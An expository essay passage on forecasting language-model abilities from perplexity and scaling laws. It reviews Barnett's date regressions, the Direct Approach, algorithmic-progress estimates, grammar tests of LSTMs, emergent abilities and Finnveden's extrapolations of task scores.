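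The formula also includes no minimum loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' later fit levels off at 1.69 nats on their own text, so a formula with a minimum might never reach 0.86.

Computation grew more slowly than Branwen assumed. A doubling every 3.4 months would have meant roughly 1,000 times GPT-3's computation by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Liu uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, or about 64 times GPT-3's.

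### Barnett's regression on time

In 2021, Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at Epoch AI, skipped computation and extrapolated directly from dates. He collected record scores from the Papers With Code website for benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers, including one from 2020 or later. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line to the loss, in bits per character, and solved for the date at which it reached a target:

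loss = a − b × year

date = (a − target) / b

Barnett's main target was 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower estimate, though he also tried values from 0.4 to 0.8. He fitted each line twice, once using each new record as a point and once using the current record every 14 days. With the first method, the median date across benchmarks was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024. The dates for some benchmarks were less than a year away, and one was 2034. He expected a human-level language model in the mid-2020s, with a lot of uncertainty.

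On the Penn Treebank, with 5.6 characters per word, a target of 0.6 bits per character is a perplexity of 10.3, and a target of 0.8 bits is 22.3. GPT-3 had already scored 20.5 on this benchmark when Barnett made his forecast, so it had passed the easiest target in his range. The hardest was a perplexity of 4.7. Changing the target moved his dates by a few years at most because his trend lines were steep. On the One Billion Word benchmark, a similar trend in record scores flattened quickly.

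Barnett pointed out several of the problems himself. He had not estimated the entropy of each benchmark's text, the website relied on user submissions, and some record-setting models had used extra training data. He also thought a curve other than a straight line might well give different dates.

Barnett posted questions to test the forecast. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021), he asked for the best Penn Treebank score by the end of 2024. The community's median was 19.9, so forecasters expected hardly any improvement on GPT-3, but Metaculus annulled the question and never scored the forecasts. On Metaculus' *When will a language model be developed that, when tested, yields approximately human-level output?* (2021), 36 forecasters gave a median of June 2024, with the middle half of their probability between May 2023 and February 2027. The median is close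 to Barnett's own date, but the question is about a model's output, so a correct answer would not show that perplexity had reached 0.6 bits per character.

### More computation and better methods

A line through record scores over time combines two trends, because developers spent more on training and found better ways to train. If spending stops growing as fast, scores will improve more slowly even if research continues at the same pace.

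Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They collected perplexities for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and the Penn Treebank, and fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which both terms shrink over time:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and the constants a and b measure progress in methods. A later model with the same N and D has a lower predicted loss, as if it were larger and trained on more text. Ho and colleagues left out the loss floor because they could not estimate it from their data, and they report that the omission made little difference to the rate of progress.

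"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods improved prediction about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. Actual computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, doubling roughly every 6 months. This growth accounts for an estimated 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction. The transformer alone was equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in computation, with an interval of 3 to 46.

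These rates can be combined by adding the number of doublings per month. With computation doubling every 6 months and methods every 8, the total, often called effective computation, doubles every

1 / (1/6 + 1/8) = 3.4 months

This is the rate Branwen assumed for computation alone, so his 21 doublings would again take about six years. With Ho and colleagues' interval of 5 to 14 months for methods, the doublings would take 4.8 to 7.4 years. His growth rate is therefore defensible, unlike his human loss of 0.86.

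The 22,000-fold gain is uncertain. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving of that size between any two models in their data. Developers usually introduced new methods and larger models together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Teams may also have adopted more favorable ways of scoring over time. Finally, Ho and colleagues count better training text as an improvement in methods.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much computation each had saved. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated from other studies that the remaining ones accounted for less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold. Further experiments suggested that most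 of the difference comes from methods whose benefit grows with the amount of computation.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a forecaster can't treat the two rates as independent. A developer who keeps using small models would see much slower progress than a halving every 8 months suggests, and a slowdown in spending would also reduce the gains from better methods. The combined figure of 3.4 months would then hold only while computation keeps growing at its past rate.

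More recent work also measures progress without perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' capabilities and checks its rate of progress by looking for later models that match an earlier one's capability with less computation, or exceed it with about the same amount. These comparisons depend less on a fitted formula, but they measure the rate of progress in capability, which may differ from the rate for next-word prediction.

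### The Direct Approach

Barnett abandoned his 2021 method because it set the threshold for human-level prediction at the entropy of English. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E, the loss floor in their formula, as that same entropy. Reaching human level would then require infinite computation, as Barnett explains in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. The threshold has to be somewhat above the floor, and he needed a way to determine how far.

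Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method that became known as the Direct Approach. It is based on how much text a judge has to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the judge needs more text than a scientific paper contains, they argue, the model should be able to write papers as well as the people it imitates.

The link to loss comes from a standard statistical test. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and knows both the probability p that human writers would produce each token and the probability q that the model would. The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the logarithm of the odds in favor of a human changes by

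ln(p / q) = −ln q − (−ln p)

If a person did write the text, the average of −ln q is the model's loss L, and the average of −ln p is the entropy of human writing, which the formula calls E. Each token therefore adds L − E nats of evidence on average. The evidence goes up and down along the way, but a judge who stops at odds of r to 1 needs about

tokens = ln r / (L − E)

Halving the gap between the loss and the floor doubles the length of text. Real judges don't know p and q, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they learn more slowly from each token by a constant slowdown factor s:

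tokens = s × ln r / (L − E)

If the slowdown is 10 and the judge requires odds of 10 to 1, a model's loss must be within 0.023 nats per token of the floor to go undetected for 1,000 tokens.

The last step is to turn the gap into computation. If a developer divides computation C between parameters and text in the best way, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give, in Liu's version,

L − E = 1,070 / C^0.154

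The table applies this to several amounts of computation, again with odds of 10 to 1.

| Training operations | L − E (nats) | Perfect judge (tokens) | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate for GPT-4) | 0.136 | 17 | 170 | 850 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.026 | 90 | 900 | 4,500 |
| 10³⁵ | 0.0044 | 530 | 5,300 | 26,000 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 0.0007 | 3,100 | 31,000 | 160,000 |

Doubling the length of text takes a hundred times the computation, so being wrong about the slowdown factor by a factor of 5 changes the required computation by a factor of about 35,000. Barnett and Besiroglu took their values from a poll of colleagues, who put the slowdown factor between about 10 and 290 (the 15th and 85th percentiles). Liu estimated 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after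 some 30 to 50 tokens from each side. The game used several models, but Liu had a computation estimate only for GPT-4, so this range is also rough.

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A poll put the necessary length of text between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. Barnett's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with the methods of 2022, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable upper limit. To get a date, the model adds forecasts of spending, hardware prices and improvements in methods. One reader put 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ into another researcher's model of these trends and got 2029 and 2044. Assuming faster progress in software changed the dates to 2027 and 2033.

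### Objections and replies

One critic objected that a fitted floor such as E reflects the models' design and training, and may not equal the entropy of human writing. Barnett replied that a sufficiently flexible family of models should approach the true entropy, but conceded that real models may not, partly because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text. An error in E matters more here than in ordinary loss forecasts because the method depends on the small difference between L and E. Besiroglu's later re-estimate raised the floor by 0.12 nats, nearly as much as GPT-4's estimated gap of 0.136.

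The same critic asked why a model's loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are so bad at predicting tokens. The Direct Approach answers this objection well because it compares the model with the text people write, so people's skill at predicting tokens doesn't matter.

Another objection is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to general text, mostly from the web, and the constants could be quite different for scientific papers. A good new paper also contains something that earlier papers do not, so a model might imitate the literature convincingly without discovering anything. Barnett largely accepted these criticisms and wrote that his method would most likely be useless for forecasting, but he still thought it was better than its main rival, which estimated the necessary computation from biological comparisons such as the size of the brain.

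The derivation is also weak because training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while a judge often has to read text the model has written. Liu assumes that the two cases are about equally hard when the model is close to human. But suppose a model is perfect except that 1% of its tokens are nonsense. Its loss is only 0.01 nats above the floor, so with a slowdown of 10 it should pass as human for about 2,300 tokens, yet a reader would see the first nonsense token after about 100.

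Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Comparing the volunteers' results with those of a perfect judge would give the slowdown factor and show whether it stays constant across models. Liu doubted that anyone could calculate the perfect judge's result, because nobody knows the exact probability that people would write a given passage. He suggested using two language models instead, since their probabilities are known.

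Barnett and Besiroglu present their answer as an upper bound, because a model can be highly competent without imitating people. A chess program can beat any grandmaster while playing moves no grandmaster would. Liu's calculation suggests that the bound may be too high to help predict a date. With a slowdown of 10, he estimates that GPT-4 would last about 150 words. A 4,000-word scientific paper is 27 times as long and would take about 2 billion times the computation. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, as he assumes, that computation would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Besiroglu's re-estimated constants raise the exponent from 0.154 to 0.178, which lowers the increase in computation to about 100 million times and the cost to about 10 years of world output. Liu concludes that the first AI able to write such papers will not be a scaled-up GPT.

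## Judging what lower perplexity says about capabilities

Forecasts of when models will reach a given perplexity matter mostly because people expect useful abilities to come with it. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) tested this for English grammar in *Quantity doesn’t buy quality syntax with neural language models*, training 125 LSTMs of different widths on different amounts of text.

### Grammar, width and training text

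The LSTMs had two layers of 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 units each. Their training corpora contained 2, 10, 20, 40 or 80 million words of Wikipedia, with five different samples for each corpus size. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The author next to the guards has books" and the same sentence with "have". This pair is fairly hard because the plural "guards" comes right before a verb that has to agree with "author". An LSTM passed an item if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

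Accuracy improved as the layers grew from 100 to 400 units, but not beyond that. By contrast, the perplexity of the 2016 LSTMs on the One Billion Word Benchmark kept falling by about 10% with each doubling from 512 to 2,048 units, though those models had ten times as much training text. Accuracy also rose when the training text grew from 2 to 10 million words and from 20 to 40 million, but there was no evidence of improvement from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million. With at least 10 million words, accuracy was over 99% when the verb directly followed its subject, but it leveled off at around 70% in clauses that leave out "that", as in "the movies the security guard has are good".

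Van Schijndel and colleagues then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They measured how much one doubling of the corpus had reduced the error rate, and assumed that every further doubling would reduce it by the same percentage:

doublings needed = ln(current error / human error) ÷ ln(error before a doubling / error after it)

The main estimate used the doubling from 20 to 40 million words and gave more than 10 billion tokens for every construction on which the LSTMs still trailed people. The table shows some of the results from repeating the calculation with the other doublings.

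| Construction | Tokens needed, from the 10 to 20 million doubling | From 20 to 40 million | From 40 to 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coordinated verb phrases | never (error rose) | 9 × 10³¹ | 10²² |
| Long coordinated verb phrases | 4 × 10⁷⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Agreement across an object relative clause | 7 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same, without "that" | 10³⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
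| Simple reflexives ("injured himself") | never (error rose) | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ |

For short coordinated verb phrases, such as "the authors laugh and have books", the two finite projections differ by a factor of 9 billion. Starting from 80 million tokens, reaching 9 × 10³¹ takes about 80 doublings and reaching 10²² takes about 47. If the error had to fall by half, it would fall by 0.9% per doubling in the first case and 1.5% in the second. At an error rate of 30%, those rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy per doubling, which could easily be chance. Van Schijndel and colleagues' own tests found no evidence that any of the three doublings of training data had improved accuracy on this construction, so the rate of improvement may well be zero and can't support a projection.

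Van Schijndel and colleagues also compared their LSTMs with two early transformers, GPT and BERT, which had trained on 1 billion and 3.3 billion words. In seven of ten kinds of subject-verb agreement, the transformers did no better than the LSTMs. They concluded that reliable grammar would probably require networks with more built-in structure, or explicit teaching. But the comparison was loose. The transformers' scores came from a study that used a different scoring method and less common verbs. BERT was also given only the words before the verb, although it had trained with words on both sides.

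This broader conclusion is the part that now looks wrong. Current chatbots write many pages with hardly any agreement errors, and their developers didn't have to build English grammar into the networks. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), who had read tens of thousands of samples, wrote that even the smallest GPT-2 truly grasped the regularity of syntax. GPT-2's training text contained roughly 12 billion tokens, near the bottom of the projected range. Fluent writing is weaker evidence than a score on the same test, since a model can avoid constructions it handles poorly. The projection for LSTMs remains untested because nobody has trained an LSTM on anything like 10²² tokens.

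### How a skill can disappear in the average

A model can gain a skill without much change in its perplexity, because most words in a text don't depend on that skill. Suppose that one word in 200 is a verb whose form depends on a distant subject. Model A always splits its probability evenly between the singular and the plural form. Model B gives 99% of that probability to the correct form and is otherwise identical. On these verbs, B's loss is lower by ln(0.99 / 0.5), or 0.683 nats. Over the whole text, the difference is

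0.683 / 200 = 0.0034 nats

If model A has a perplexity of 30, model B's is 29.9. Yet B would answer nearly every item correctly in a test of these verbs, while A would do no better than guessing.

Doubling the width of the 2016 LSTMs lowered their loss by about 0.107 nats, 31 times the reduction of 0.0034 nats expected from this skill. The improvement could have included the skill, or it could have come entirely from better estimates of how often common words occur, and a perplexity curve doesn't show which. Retraining the same network from different random weights can also change the loss by more than 0.0034 nats. Unfamiliar test text can cause larger differences, as with GPT-2's poor score on the One Billion Word Benchmark.

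### What a small gain in loss is worth

Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable. A model that guesses uniformly among bytes has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell words brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn things that affect few characters of text, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story.

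Branwen gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns gives "he" and "she" equal probability, while one that does can confidently predict "she". This lowers the loss by one bit over the 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Almost any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but most people would miss such a small improvement on a graph of the loss. He thinks many remaining errors, such as having someone die and later speak, account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

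He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of 2020, and expects most of what people call intelligence to lie in that gap. The human figure is doubtful, since people did much worse in the betting experiment and worse than small transformers in Redwood's experiment. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because text contains passages that only a good reasoner could predict, whether or not people are good at predicting text overall.

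Branwen also argues from GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. He estimated that the loss had halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% reduction would bring. The first number appears to be in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 is a loss of 2.30 nats, so the reduction was about 25%. The correction slightly strengthens his case, because GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in loss than he thought. His formula predicted a loss of about 1.24 nats with a thousand times GPT-3's computation, a further reduction of 28%.

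Nostalgebraist accepts much of this argument, including that loss will keep falling with more computation and text, that it may approach the text's true entropy, and that a perfect predictor would need a large share of human abilities. The disagreement is about how much ability each affordable increase in scale brings. If the most important abilities affect only the last tiny fraction of the loss, developers might need impossibly large models to reach them. The remaining improvement could also be too small to measure without much larger test sets.

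In the essay, Nostalgebraist also questions whether GPT-3 was much more capable than smaller models. OpenAI mostly tested it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. On most tasks, it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that developers had fine-tuned on examples of the task. Either the prompts revealed only part of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little. A larger model may also do better on prompted tests because it is better at recognizing which task to do, rather than at doing it. Nostalgebraist later stopped fully endorsing every claim in the essay and added that another method of adapting GPT models, published in March 2021, had made them competitive with BERT models of similar size.

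In a reply to the essay, the writer janus gave an example of how much the prompt matters. GPT-3 correctly sorted lists of five whole numbers 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, 50% when it included ten solved examples, and 76% when it looked like code documentation. The model and its pretraining loss were the same in all three tests, so a better prompt can considerably shift a graph of task scores against loss.

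### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

If abilities depend on small changes in loss, a larger model might acquire one with little warning. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this in 2022, calling such abilities "emergent abilities". *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes the phenomenon on some tasks, where models below a certain size score close to chance or show no trend. Forecasters can't extrapolate from those models' scores.

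Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its score is that chance to the fifth power.

| Probability of the right digit | Loss per digit (nats) | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
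| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% |

The first improvement doubles the chance of getting a digit right and the second raises it by half, but the score for complete answers stays below 10%. Somebody who looked only at that score would think the ability appeared suddenly near the end, even though the loss per digit falls throughout.

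Nostalgebraist found a similar effect with American presidents. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters seemed to name George Washington as every president, while models with 3 billion gave the correct order. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, the smaller ones often ranked the right name among their ten most likely answers, even when another name came first. A test that counted only the first answer would have missed this partial knowledge.

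The jump matters to users whatever the metric, because they usually need the whole answer. Janus pointed out that the effect is much larger for long tasks. If a task takes 100 tokens and one serious mistake ruins it, a model that is right 90% of the time per token succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. If only one token is acceptable at each step, the change from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss on these tokens by just 0.009 nats.

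Nostalgebraist answered that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet the text improves smoothly as models grow. One reason is that a strange word usually damages a text without ruining it. Another is that even small models choose acceptable words most of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the steps produces a jump only on tasks where growth takes the model's reliability at each step through the critical range.

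According to Lourie and colleagues, a 2025 study by Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that some sudden improvements persist even with better metrics. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks that improved smoothly and two that jumped at around 100 billion parameters. It makes sense for a forecaster to record the probability of the right answer as well as the score, but that probability may not show every improvement in advance.

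There is better evidence that abilities depend more on loss than on model size. Lourie and colleagues cite three studies, including one by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues from 2024, in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to score about the same on other tasks, even if they differed in size or amount of training text. A small model trained for longer can therefore gain the same abilities as a large one trained for less time. Loss is thus a useful summary of scale, although it doesn't show which ability will improve when loss next falls.

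### Finnveden's forecast

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used this idea to forecast task scores. He used eight sizes of GPT-3, for which OpenAI had published both loss and scores on many tests. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, which was more text than the small ones needed for efficient training. The extra text raised the small models' scores, so plotting scores against size would have understated the benefit of larger models. Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead, and used Kaplan and colleagues' formula to work out the parameters and data needed to reach lower losses.

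To compare different kinds of tests, he rescaled each score:

rescaled score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

On a test with two possible answers, for example, 75% accuracy becomes 50% if a perfect score is possible, because 75% is halfway between that and random guessing. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories and weighted them equally. Otherwise, the largest models' sudden improvement on the ten arithmetic tests would have dominated the average.

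Scores in most task categories improved at similar rates and were close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words did not improve at first, then rose quickly. ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, was also an exception. Its questions were chosen because they fooled earlier models, and even the largest GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on them.

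Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that level off near a perfect score. He thought the straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%, while the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He considered them more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. After allowing for better software and possible shortages of text, he lowered this to perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, and he expected cheaper hardware to cut it by another factor of ten within five to ten years.

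He was more cautious about what such scores would mean, because models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical regularities that its creators overlooked. He thought even a model that did nearly perfectly on all these tests would probably remain much worse than people at many important tasks. But he expected that, with some further work, it would be good enough to automate jobs such as customer service and parts of research assistance.

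The first check came in 2022 from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found its average score right on the trend from the GPT-3 models. Individual categories varied:

- SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was above the trend.
- Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on it.
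- Question answering, completing passages, and working out which noun a pronoun refers to were below it.

The improvement on ANLI was also large, though a sigmoid made this unsurprising.

This is a reasonable success for the average, but the test covered only a small increase in computation. PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, while the forecast of near-perfect scores involved increases of a thousand to a million times. Google had not published a comparable loss for PaLM, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training text. An error in that estimate could have canceled an error in the relation between loss and scores. He also noted that the average depended on his arbitrary weighting of the categories, and that PaLM should have beaten the old trend if training methods had improved since GPT-3.

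Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing computation between model size and training data was inefficient, so developers could expect a given score sooner than the original forecast implied. Finnveden could not put the new formula directly into his graph, because the two teams had measured loss on different text, split into different tokens. In 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, though he had GPT-4's results on only a few of the benchmarks.

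### Predicting scores in 2025 and 2026

Predictions can be good on average but poor for many individual tasks. Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, where accuracy was expected to follow a simple curve in the loss. In the simplest case, plotting accuracy against perplexity gives a straight line. Accuracy improved in this way on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no visible trend.

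The results also depended on the validation text, which is the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, both groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on C4 again seemed to do better at the same loss on code, but those trained on RedPajama seemed to do better at the same loss on C4. Lower perplexity on one text can thus mean higher or lower scores, depending on the training data and the task.

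Some of the 28 failures may be due more to the experiments than to the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's team and a later team had used. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in the Gadre team's experiments but followed a clean curve in the later team's. The teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, the later team's models had losses too similar to show a trend, but one appeared across the wider range of losses in the Gadre team's experiments. Lourie and colleagues left out another test, SIQA, because the testing software had contained wrong answers. So the 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and shouldn't be read as the general success rate of forecasts.

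Loss predicts ability more reliably when the training data is held constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had similar abilities even if they differed in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. The paper's own experiments compared two transformer designs that apply normalization, a stabilizing step, at different points in each layer. On several easy tests, both designs followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.

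These results are compatible with the 28 irregular tasks. If two designs have learned from the same text, the one that reaches a given loss with less compute is probably the better choice, whatever abilities come with that loss. A developer can make this comparison without predicting scores on particular tasks. To forecast when a model will pass a certain exam, the developer also needs to know the shape of the curve for that exam, including the part beyond the models already trained. If the training text differs, the developer can't rely on loss even to compare designs, because models with equal loss may have different abilities.

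To recover information that the average loss leaves out, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid-shaped formula. The method also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. Predictions with an average error of two points are much less useful when the expected gain is three points than when it is 20.

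*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) leaves out loss and predicts accuracy directly from training computation. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a simple power law when the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Another version of the formula allows the ratio to vary. Predicting accuracy directly avoids errors from predicting loss first, but the formula was still fitted to one developer's models and training text. The twelve benchmarks are also a narrower test than the 46 tasks Lourie and colleagues examined.

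### Gains made after pretraining

All of these methods start from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do a lot more training before releasing a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If a pretrained model finds the right approach to a certain kind of mathematics problem in only 5% of its attempts, reinforcement learning can make that approach its usual one. The model's loss on ordinary web pages need not fall, because few of them contain such solutions, and it may even rise, as one Phi-3 model's did after fine-tuning.

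A model can also do better without any change to its weights if it uses more computation while answering. It may write out intermediate steps, check them, and try another approach if one fails. Consider again the model that succeeds 5% of the time. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Making many attempts helps most when a program can recognize the right answer, for instance by running code against tests. The pretraining loss is the same whether the model makes one attempt or fifty. Janus noticed in 2021 that larger models were much better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while their accuracy in a single step improved more gradually.

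Tools have a similar effect. A model that often multiplies large numbers incorrectly can give the right product if it uses a calculator when needed and enters the numbers correctly. A search engine can supply facts that were not in the training text. The score then depends partly on the tools and on the information in the prompt. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) partly accounts for this by predicting scores from both training computation and the amount of context a model receives. The fit used versions of Meta's Llama 2 that could read longer prompts than the original.

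It is difficult to judge older predictions about language models' capabilities from current AI systems. Nostalgebraist expected little from language models' abstract reasoning, and today's systems are far better at mathematics and programming than that suggests. But these systems combine larger pretrained models with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, so their success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lower pretraining loss.

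Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, even though GPT-5 was generally better at reasoning and programming. OpenAI has not published either model's pretraining loss, and GPT-5's could be lower if OpenAI had improved its methods or training text enough. But someone who estimated both losses from computation alone, and then predicted task scores from those losses, would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order.
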